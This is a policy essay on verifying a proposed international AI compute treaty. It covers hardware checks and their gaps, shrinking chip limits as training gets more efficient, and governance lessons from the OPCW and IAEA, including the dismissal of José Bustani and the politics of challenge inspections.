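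Measuring power use alone is much less effective against a determined cheat. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest hidden computation that a power record cannot rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, and the paper gives a schedule of work that would hide at least 41%. When the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%. On a cluster of 10,000 H100s, that would still equal 590 chips, which would reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in just under three weeks at the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

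Whoever re-runs a job can see its contents, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. During a job, the operator might save regular snapshots and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that reveals nothing about the snapshot's contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. The inspectors would later pick random segments of the job, and the operator would send the snapshots and data for those segments to the trusted data centre. The data centre would repeat the calculation and tell the inspectors only whether the results match, without showing them the model.

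They would not have to check very much. In a year, 10,000 H100s provide 87.6 million chip-hours. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 of these, or 0.3%, so the operator has to account for more than 99% of the cluster's time. But if 0.3% of the recorded segments are false, then checking 1,000 of them at random will catch at least one with probability

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data centre "a tall order", because both countries would have to trust its chips, staff and building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather raw evidence of what a cluster did without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would help with declared clusters but does not address undeclared ones.

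Inspectors could also reduce what they have to watch by making illegal training impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of giving 128 chips fast connections to each other but very slow connections to everything else, which would leave enough bandwidth for text but not for a large training run. Limiting bandwidth requires no access to code, but some newer training methods can work over slow connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents at ordinary internet speeds.

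The most private method would put the check inside the hardware. A small secure processor would sit next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the hardware if someone tampers with it. The processor would count the chip's operations and sign a statement such as "this job used less than 10²² FLOP". An inspector could check the signature from another country without learning anything else about the job. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed this design as needing research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to do the work, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

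| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with managed access | How many chips there are, and which ones | Usable now | The state may hide something in the closed areas |
| Current sensors | Whether work fits the declared pattern | Tested on one chip | A corrupted reference recording |
| Slow external connections | How the chips are connected | Feasible soon with separate network equipment | Training methods that need little communication |
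| Re-running random segments | Whether the operator's records are true | Research; no trusted data centre exists | Chips missing from the records |
| Secure processors | A signed statement about each job | Research | Physical tampering |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. For the next few years, an authority would have to rely on people inside large data centres, supported by sensors. That is intrusive for the owners, but it need not affect anyone else.

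Secure processors also create a new danger if they can be turned off remotely, because a foreign government could then close a company down even if the chips kept all its secrets. The MIRI draft would allow the processors to include a switch that the governing council could use to turn them off if it could not verify compliance. Ansari expects many states to reject this, because whoever controls the switch has power over every country that uses the chips.

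### Clusters that nobody declares

None of these methods finds a hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape outside detection. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The paper cites a program for finding data centres in satellite images that identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

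The MIRI limit of 16 chips is far below that. To find clusters of this size, investigators would need sales records, informants and interviews. Verification at this scale starts to resemble the general surveillance that its critics fear, because investigators would have to examine the affairs of many innocent buyers to find one violator. Electricity records would not narrow the search much. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a 100-kilowatt load, enough for about 100 chips, is typical of mid-sized commercial customers, of which there are millions.

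A higher limit would avoid much of this. *A Narrow Path* would start regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would start at about 1,000 H100s. Both proposals can leave smaller clusters unregulated because they ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about 32 years. However, developers could then legally train models with a thousand times as much computation as the MIRI draft allows. Negotiators who want the stricter ban have to accept closer monitoring of small clusters.

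### How fast the limit would have to fall

Better training methods make this worse. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cluster of

16 ÷ *g*ᵗ

chips can do what 16 chips can do today. To keep the same level of assurance, the authority would have to lower the limit to that number.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years | Limit falls to one chip after |
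|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.7 chips | 7.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 years |
| 3 times | 5.3 chips | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.7 chips | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1.5 years |

Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, does this kind of calculation at roughly a fifth of the speed of an H100. If progress is threefold a year, the limit would fall to the level of a single gaming card in four years. At sixfold a year, it would take about two and a half.

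Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 6.3 a year. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then estimated how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than more computation. Their central estimate was sixfold, but the range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because only three families of models had enough data to show how ability grows with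 computation.

Small clusters may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the important innovations from 2012 to 2023, when training was estimated to have become 22,000 times more efficient. For small training runs, the innovations could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Over eleven years, that is an improvement of at most about 1.5 times a year, the slowest rate in the table. Most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more as runs get larger, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

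This is only partly reassuring. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and 16 H100s could train a far larger model in two years, so the rate that matters for the treaty is probably higher. A treaty might also change the pattern. Researchers have so far had good reason to look for methods that work well on enormous clusters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long-term limit on computing power, they might develop methods that make increasingly better use of small training runs. Such methods would undermine a 16-chip limit more than any others.

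### Watching researchers instead

The MIRI draft bans research into more efficient training partly to keep the limit from falling. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call it "certainly not morally desirable". They therefore propose monitoring thousands of researchers to avoid monitoring hundreds of millions of computers.

This is a good trade-off if only the number of people affected matters, but it intrudes much more on each person, since it affects what they may study, publish and teach, and who may employ them. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. But a new method for training medical models may work just as well for general ones, and officials would have to decide whether the exemption covers it.

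Not all the precedents Scher and colleagues offer are encouraging. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. The United States also used arms export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996. The same mathematics now protects online banking and private messages, so enforcing those rules more successfully would have done a good deal of harm.

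The ban might also fail. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) warns that states may refuse to open their classified research programmes to inspectors. Tracking people also becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research. The authority would then have to check what people use existing models for, and Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. Monitoring at that level would reach many ordinary businesses and could involve reading what their staff ask an AI to do.

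Barnett uses this to argue for acting early, before anyone has trained a model that would need such controls. It is also a reason to decide in advance where monitoring must stop. Negotiators could add a floor to the treaty, which the MIRI draft lacks, to keep consumer computers outside the authority's reach however much training methods improve. This would reduce security only slightly, because Barnett expects controls on computing power to become unworkable anyway once a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

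## Can a powerful state remove the head of the agency?

Strict limits on what inspectors may see do little good unless the Director-General will enforce them against the wishes of a powerful member. In the early 2000s the United States tried to remove two agency heads who had displeased it. It succeeded in April 2002 with José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who ran the OPCW, and failed in 2005 with Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian diplomat who ran the IAEA.

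### The campaign against Bustani

Bustani became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later, the member states gave him a second term by acclamation, a year early, ending in May 2005. In letters collected in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), he recalled that the United States had proposed the early vote. Secretary of State Colin Powell called the agency's accomplishments "very impressive" in February 2001, and an American representative thanked Bustani for his "tireless work" that May. But in January 2002 American diplomats asked Brazil to recall him, although he did not work for Brazil, and on 28 February they asked him directly to resign.

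In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American ambassador, Mahley (2002), accused Bustani of overspending in 2000, failing to keep the council accurately informed and treating staff arbitrarily. In *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, Brugger (2002) reported that an American official said the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee. The United States also alleged that Bustani had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him. If true, this was a serious abuse of an inspectorate's powers.

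Bustani answered that members had given the agency too little money, that the United States was €1.6 million behind on its payments, and that Americans nominated by Washington had run the agency's finances from the start. Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined the budget later that year, and their findings support both sides. *Chemical Weapons* (2002) concluded that the OPCW had never based its budgets on accurate forecasts, and that this was partly why it completed only 200 of the 293 inspections planned for 2001. But countries with chemical weapons sites also owed the agency more than $2 million for past inspections, including $1.4 million owed by the United States.

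Bustani thought the complaints about management were a pretext. He was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the Bush administration was arguing that Iraq had chemical weapons. He told the Star-Advertiser, in *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, that his experts had said Iraq's stocks no longer existed, so an inspection would have undermined the case for invasion. John Bolton, the under-secretary of state who led the campaign against him, insisted that Bustani was removed for incompetence and "made that argument after we invaded".

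Bolton had the date wrong, because a State Department official was already calling Bustani's claim about Iraq "silly" in March 2002, a year before the invasion, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). The United States had also listed Iraq among its own complaints, objecting that Bustani had offered his inspectors for work that belonged to the UN. Avis Bohlen, a former deputy of Bolton's, told the Associated Press in 2005 that the idea of removing Bustani did not start with Bolton, but that the Iraq initiative made Bolton decide Bustani had to go. Most likely, American officials already disliked how Bustani ran the agency, and the Iraq initiative led them to campaign for his removal.

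The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. According to *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (Mills, 2002), an informal account of a meeting on 18 March, Mahley told American employees of the agency that the United States would pay nothing more if Bustani stayed. He apparently added that his government was ready to "bring the Organization down" and that other large contributors might also stop paying. By then, the European Union had urged Bustani to resign for the agency's sake, because the United States would not give way. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani reminded members that the United States had already paid half of its €12 million for the year, and asked whether the remaining €6 million was too high a price for the agency's independence.

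Bustani's conduct was less principled than his speeches. On 5 April he wrote to every member's foreign minister that he would give the largest contributors no special treatment. That same day, according to Mahley, he privately offered to replace his deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States". The Americans refused, and Mahley read the offer out to the conference. The episode shows what a head who fears dismissal may offer to keep the job, and another government might have accepted and kept the deal secret.

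### Two votes with different rules

The United States began in March by asking the council to call on Bustani to resign. The motion needed votes from two-thirds of the council's 41 members, or 28, and got 17. Bustani offered to submit to an independent inquiry, perhaps arranged by the UN Secretary-General, but the United States declined.

They then gathered enough support to call a special session of the full conference. The agency's Legal Adviser had already told the council that the convention has no provision for ending a Director-General's term early, an opinion reproduced in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). The conference treated the dismissal as an ordinary matter of substance, which needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Abstentions do not count as votes under that rule, so each one lowers the number of votes a motion needs to pass. Bustani had warned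 governments about this by letter and asked those who wanted him to stay to vote no.

The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists Germany, Japan, India and Britain among the 48 states that voted on 22 April to dismiss Director-General José Bustani. Russia, China and Brazil were among the seven that voted against, and France was among the 43 that abstained.

| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstained | Support among votes cast | Support among all members |
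|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, March | 17 | 5 | 18 | 77% | 41% |
| Conference, April | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | 33% |

The council's motion in March failed even though a larger share of members backed it than backed the conference's motion in April, which passed. The March motion would have succeeded under the conference's voting rule. Under the council's rule, the Americans would have needed the votes of 97 of the 145 member states in April, when only 98 took part. Even under the conference's rule, Bustani would have kept his job if 18 of the abstaining states had voted for him.

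The British government explained Bustani's dismissal by saying that he had lost the confidence of a significant number of the council's members (Hansard, 2002). By that reasoning, a state can create the grounds for a dismissal by campaigning for one. The United States paid the rest of its annual dues on 15 May, according to Tregonning's *Emerging From a Trial by Fire?* (2002).

### What the judges decided

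Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international agencies. Three judges ruled in his favour in July 2003 (*Judgment No. 2232*).

The OPCW's lawyers argued that the tribunal should not hear the case. They said only staff could appeal to it, and that staff meant the people who worked under the Director-General. The judges replied that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the Director-General the same duty of independence as the inspectors, so the Director-General is also an international civil servant. The lawyers also called the dismissal a political act by the agency's highest body. The judges said that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political, and that the tribunal can review it whatever the rank of the body that made it. Bustani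 had skipped the agency's internal appeals procedure, but the judges excused this because his successor would have made the final decision.

On the dismissal itself, the judges found that the Americans had called the special session correctly, but that the conference's stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in the Director-General, was extremely vague. They held that the independence of international officials protects the organisation as well as the officials, and that a fixed term helps secure that independence for an agency's head. If the body that appoints the head could also dismiss them at its "unfettered discretion", officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had made a defence before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had answered the charges only to the governments that were about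 to vote on them.

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded him his salary up to May 2005, minus what the agency had paid him when he left. It also awarded him €50,000 of the €1 million he had sought for moral injury, and €5,000 in costs.

Bustani did not ask for his job back and did not get it. He filed his complaint on 19 July 2002, and six days later the conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina for a four-year term. By the time of the judgment, Pfirter had been in office for almost a year. Reinstating Bustani would have meant removing a second Director-General who had done nothing wrong, and the United States could again have threatened to stop paying.

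The judgment cost the United States little, because the OPCW had to pay the damages and its members share its expenses. The judges did not need to rule on Bustani's claim that American pressure amounted to a misuse of authority, since they had already found the dismissal unlawful. A government that wants to remove an agency head can therefore expect the head to be replaced, and the organisation to be ordered to pay damages a year or so later.

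### Why ElBaradei survived

ElBaradei had led the IAEA since 1997, and his second term ended in 2005. Before the invasion of Iraq, he had reported that his inspectors found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and American inspectors later confirmed this. He was also more cautious about Iran than the US government wanted. The United States officially objected to a third term on the principle that nobody should run a UN agency for more than two. Some governments had adopted that principle in Geneva, but it was not binding, and ElBaradei's two predecessors had served for 20 and 16 years.

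American officials searched dozens of intercepted calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats for material to use against him, according to *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004). Officials who had read the transcripts told Linzer that the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing. The State Department also looked for a rival candidate. Its favourite, the Australian foreign minister Alexander Downer, declined to run. Possible candidates from South Korea and Brazil were at a disadvantage because the IAEA was investigating their countries' nuclear work.

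The voting rule favoured the United States more than it had in 2002. Pomper's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* explains that, by custom, an IAEA candidate who cannot win two-thirds of the 35-member board stands aside, so the United States needed only eleven other members to join it. It appeared to be alone when it formally announced its opposition in April 2005, according to JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005). The board postponed the vote until June. The United States dropped its opposition shortly before the meeting, after Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had met ElBaradei, and the board recommended him for a third term by consensus.

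ElBaradei had much stronger allies than Bustani. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want a fight over the IAEA's leadership during the talks. After the Iraq war, even friendly governments suspected that Washington wanted revenge. The OPCW was also a little-known agency short of money, and its members could dismiss Bustani before looking for a successor, while the IAEA's board had no willing candidate other than ElBaradei. The American share of the budget was similar at both agencies, about a quarter at the IAEA and 22% at the OPCW, so it does not explain the different results.

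ElBaradei may still have faced pressure to give something in return. A Western diplomat told Dawn that the United States had backed him in the hope that he would take a tougher line on Iran. The diplomat may have been guessing, but governments can ask for such a favour whenever an agency head seeks another term.

### What each protection costs

A single long term would remove that opportunity. Had the IAEA appointed its heads for one term of seven or eight years, ElBaradei would have left on time and nobody could have called it a punishment. But members would have to keep a poor manager for longer. The OPCW's members could have declined to renew Bustani in 2000 without proving anything against him, whereas a head on a single term leaves early only by resigning or being dismissed. A single term would not have saved Bustani, because members could still have dismissed him.

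The treaty could allow dismissal only for stated causes. Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian disarmament organisation, suggested three in a paper for the 2002 conference: corruption, disregard of the governing bodies' directions, and going beyond the head's legal powers. Scott found none of them among the roughly thirty American complaints. His list omits incompetence, and the OPCW's budgeting was weak, so negotiators could add persistent failure to do the job after a written warning. A hostile government could then withhold its dues and blame the head for missing inspections that the agency could no longer afford, so the treaty should exclude any failure that a complaining state helped to cause.

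A hearing before an independent panel would have tested the most serious charge against Bustani, the claim about punitive inspections. That charge should have been either proved to the members or withdrawn. Hearings take time, though, and an abusive head could use that time to destroy records or intimidate witnesses. Suspending the head would prevent this, but it would also give a hostile state what it wanted if it only needed the head out of the way for a few months. It would be safer to restrict the head's access to the evidence and give the panel a deadline of perhaps sixty days.

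How the treaty counts abstentions matters more than the size of the majority. If dismissal needs two-thirds of all members, every government that abstains or stays away in effect votes for the head, and a head with a corrupt but loyal following could be almost impossible to remove. If it needs two-thirds of the votes cast, a third of the membership can be enough, as it was at the OPCW in 2002. Negotiators could require both two-thirds of the votes cast and more than half of all members. At the OPCW, that would have meant 73 votes, which a well-founded case could have won but which was far more than the Americans had.

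The threat to withhold money probably led to Bustani's removal, and secure funding would weaken such threats. A reserve could cover the largest contributor's dues for a year. It would have to be bigger if contributors acted together, since the United States and Japan together paid almost half of the OPCW's budget. The treaty could also take away a state's vote on the head's future as soon as it withholds money. At the OPCW, members lose their votes only after falling two full years behind, so the United States could have stopped paying and still helped to choose the next Director-General. But an agency with plenty of money can ignore justified complaints, so members should still be able to cut the budget by a collective vote, which at least requires one government to persuade others.

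### A head whom two governments can recall

The MIRI draft has none of these protections. The United States and China would appoint the Director-General and could recall that person without giving a reason, presumably if both agreed. In 2002 the United States needed a third of the membership just to call the special session, whereas under this draft it would need only China's agreement to remove the head. Requiring both countries to agree is a fair safeguard while they are at odds, because a finding that angers one will often please the other. It fails if the Director-General reports that both have broken the limits, or if one government agrees to the removal in exchange for a trade concession.

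A government acting alone would have other means. ElBaradei kept his job because the United States could not find eleven other governments to oppose him, but under the MIRI draft a single objection would deny a Director-General a second term. Withholding money would also be more effective than it was at the OPCW. If the two governments split the regular budget evenly, either could withhold half of it, and the agency would need a reserve of six months' spending to last through a one-year dispute.

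If the head served a single term, governments could not punish the head by refusing renewal, but a mediocre head would stay longer. Requiring stated grounds and a hearing before removal would call for a panel outside the council, since two governments cannot impartially judge their own complaint. The Director-General's contract could give the International Labour Organization's tribunal jurisdiction, as UNESCO's has done since 1999. But Bustani's experience suggests that the case has to be reviewed before the post is vacant. The panel would need to see confidential evidence about data centres, so its members would need security clearance or a similar undertaking that both governments accept.

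A supermajority rule would add no protection on a council of two, where even a simple majority requires both votes. The drafters could instead require both council members and a majority of the other parties to approve a recall. Neither great power could then lose a head it trusted, and the two could not by themselves dismiss a head who was merely inconvenient to both. However, this rule would make it even harder to remove a corrupt Director-General who had the support of one great power. To deal with that, the treaty could require the head to leave office if the panel found grave misconduct, unless both great powers voted to keep them.

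The best argument for recall without grounds is that this Director-General could change training limits worldwide during a sixty-day hearing, and so do more damage than Bustani ever could. But the draft already lets Washington or Beijing veto the agency's decisions. If the drafters made clear that the veto applies immediately to emergency changes, either government could cancel a reckless order the same day, and the panel could take its sixty days to decide whether the Director-General should stay. A veto cannot make a negligent head act, so during the hearing the council would also need the power to order an inspection the head had refused to carry out.

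## How can dominant states steer inspections?

Even a Director-General whom nobody can dismiss cannot send inspectors to a site if the governing council refuses. Voting down an inspection is the most visible way for a powerful state to control what an agency finds, but such a state also influences where the agency looks by supplying much of the agency's intelligence and money. If the state sees more of the results than other members do, it can use the inspectors to learn about its rivals.

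### Three ways to vote on an inspection

Imagine that Brazil has electricity records suggesting that an undeclared cluster of 5,000 AI chips is running in Nevada. The United States denies it, and Brazil asks for a challenge inspection.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a requested inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If Brazil requested an inspection of the United States and both had seats, the United States would need 31 of the other 39 votes to block it, so the request would survive if nine members didn't vote to stop it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) gives the number needed to save a request as eleven, which is right when neither country has a seat.

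Under the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, an inspection cannot go ahead unless at least 30 of the 51 council members approve it, and they have 96 hours to decide. The threshold was a compromise between China, which wanted a larger majority, and the United States, which wanted a smaller one. An accused state on the council can vote on its own case. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, so the rule has never been used.

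Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree to a challenge inspection. Brazil could request one, but the United States could block it even if every other country in the coalition supported it. The United States or China could also block an inspection of an ally.

| | Inspectors go if | Can the accused vote? | Other members the accused needs on its side | An abstention helps |
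|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons treaty | Fewer than 31 of 41 members vote to stop them | No | 31 | The accuser |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | At least 30 of 51 members approve | Yes | 21 | The accused |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China both approve | Yes | None | The accused |

Suppose a third of the other members support Brazil, a third support the United States and a third abstain. The inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, because only 13 members would vote to stop it. It would be blocked under the test ban rule, because Brazil would have about 17 of the 30 votes it needs.

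Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the rule that makes the convention's inspections so hard to block. The negotiators had good reason to avoid requiring consensus in the council. Trapp (2019), a former OPCW official who advised negotiators on the treaty, writes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that suspected violations need a quick decision, which a consensus requirement could easily prevent.

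The accused has other advantages under the MIRI draft. The council considers the evidence before it votes and has no deadline, so American officials could study Brazil's electricity records while the chips were still in Nevada. If the United States did agree to an inspection, it could still reject individual inspectors, because the accuser and the accused must both approve the team. A later finding that the United States had broken the agreement would presumably need American consent too.

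For countries without a council seat, the draft is stricter than the chemical weapons treaty. They must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and in the meantime officials from another country may search vehicles leaving the site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state accused of hiding weapons gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors land, and can then argue about the boundary of the site. Greengarden explains that if the two sides have not agreed after 72 hours at the location, the boundary proposed by the inspected state becomes final. A three-day delay in an AI inspection could give a government time to move a lot of chips.

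### Why nobody has asked for a chemical inspection

As far as the public record shows, no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years, but did not ask the OPCW to inspect.

Syria offered a stronger case. After a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites. They aimed 76 of them at the Barzah research centre, where OPCW inspectors had found nothing suspicious on their two most recent visits. Those visits were inconclusive because Syria had 38 days to prepare for the first one and the inspectors did not see every part of the site. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing.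 At least twelve countries had publicly supported the strikes, so the council would probably not have blocked an inspection.

Votes were therefore not the main obstacle. A government that requests an inspection has to hand over some of its evidence, which may reveal how the government obtained it. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim they have cleared it. The accused state may also retaliate with a request of its own. China, Iran and Russia have argued that states must try every form of consultation first, which would give the accused more time. The European Union replies that the treaty only says states "should, whenever possible" consult, and that the negotiators chose this wording to replace a firmer obligation.

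The OPCW's habits also discourage accusations. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations that members owed were still missing. According to Trapp, the agency treated such failures as administrative gaps and offered technical help, to avoid the hostility that a charge of non-compliance would cause. This worked well for countries that lacked lawyers or chemists. But it also made a challenge inspection seem extreme, since members had little practice in accusing each other.

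An AI authority could adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule and still never carry out a challenge inspection. States would then rely on their own intelligence, as they did in Syria. This would be more dangerous under the MIRI draft because the draft allows military force as a last resort. If a council member vetoed an inspection, other governments would have to decide whether to act without the inspection.

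### Powers reserved for two countries

Challenge inspections would be rare under any rule, but training approvals would be routine. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would be present at the data centre and would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors could also withhold permission or demand changes, and the draft does not limit their grounds for doing so or set a deadline.

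The United States and China would have this power over each other, which should restrain both. If Chinese inspectors refused American runs without good reason, American inspectors could refuse Chinese ones. South Korea would have no such protection, because its companies would have to satisfy both governments while no Korean inspector would have a say over a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen. An American official who wanted to help an American company could delay a Korean competitor by asking it for another revision.

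The two governments would also control who can make chips. Under Article VI, any sale of equipment for manufacturing AI chips would need the council's consensus, even between countries that had signed. Either Washington or Beijing could stop ASML from selling a machine to a factory in South Korea. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. That is a real risk, but the rule would also let the two countries block new competitors to their own chipmakers.

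The Technical Body's duty to pass everything it learns to both governments could also expose informants. If a Chinese engineer told it about a secret data centre, it would have to withhold the engineer's name but pass the report to China. If only a dozen people knew about the data centre, the report would probably identify its source. Japanese intelligence officers who knew about the site would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

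The draft requires challenge inspectors to protect sensitive information and report only what is relevant to the agreement. These requirements protect a Korean company's secrets only if the inspectors and the company agree on what is relevant. Training code is plainly relevant to a rule about training methods, but it is also what a competitor would most like to see.

### When inspectors gather intelligence for others

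American intelligence used UN inspectors in this way in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent the commission most of its inspectors and paid their salaries. When Iraq hid evidence, the inspectors began listening to the radio traffic of the security units they believed were moving it. Some of these units also guarded Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could not decode all the traffic, so they turned to foreign intelligence services, including those of the United States, Britain and Israel.

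In 1998 the United States took over much of the eavesdropping. American analysts received the recordings and decided what to pass back to the commission. In early 1999 American newspapers reported on this arrangement and said that American technicians had also hidden separate listening equipment in the commission's camera network to intercept Iraqi military messages, apparently without telling the commission's leaders. The Clinton administration said it had been helping the inspectors do their job. Richard Butler, then the commission's head, denied letting anyone use it for other purposes. But in 2002 his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said that the United States and other governments had pushed for inspections that served their own interests, including attempts to learn where Saddam Hussein was.

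The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let the commission return. Iraq had complained about spies for years, often as an excuse for obstruction, so the newspaper reports did great damage by showing it was partly right. The Security Council replaced the commission a year later with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving none in return.

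Iran made a similar accusation in June 2025. Iranian officials and media said that documents taken from Israel showed that the IAEA had passed confidential information to the Israelis, including the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. The IAEA rejected the accusation, and outsiders have not been able to confirm it. The names alone are weak evidence, because the Security Council had published at least two of them, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, in a sanctions list in 2007.

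Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left the country in early July. Whether or not it was true, the accusation that the IAEA had passed information to a member's intelligence service gave Iran's government a reason to keep inspectors out. The IAEA could at least reply that passing on such information would break its own rules. The Technical Body could not give that reply about the United States and China, because the MIRI draft requires it to share information with both governments to support their own verification efforts, which build on their intelligence services.

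### Tips and dues

Inspection agencies need outside intelligence because they have no spies and few satellites. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA used documents and satellite images from member states to investigate Iran, and that such intelligence also led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. They decided against giving their proposed Technical Body its own intelligence service, which would be unprecedented, so the body would depend on tips, mainly from governments.

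A government can steer the agency without lying, by choosing which tips to give it. American intelligence would report a hidden cluster in China much more readily than one in an allied country. If two rivals supplied evidence, the agency would at least hear about violations by both, but neither has much reason to report on its own friends. Commercial satellite images and the automatic use of electricity data would make the agency less dependent on what governments choose to share, though they would miss many small sites.

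Money can influence inspections even without a deliberate threat. In November 2026, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the agency was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American dues (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). She planned to pause operations in December, and the agency might have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) had warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker 2026) pointed out that the State Department itself had credited the two affected agencies with directly advancing American security.

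Late payments by the United States can influence inspections even if it does not want any particular one stopped. A secretariat short of money has to choose which visits to cancel, and it has an obvious reason not to annoy the government whose payment it is waiting for. In 2002 the United States used this dependence openly when it threatened to stop paying the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons unless its director-general, José Bustani, left.

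### What the treaty record shows

A team at an AI safety hackathon in 2026 examined whether arms control treaties generally concentrate power in this way. They coded 128 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the work of reporting and complying) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose together, but recourse lagged behind both. Bilateral agreements had the most inspection and the heaviest duties. Multilateral agreements offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

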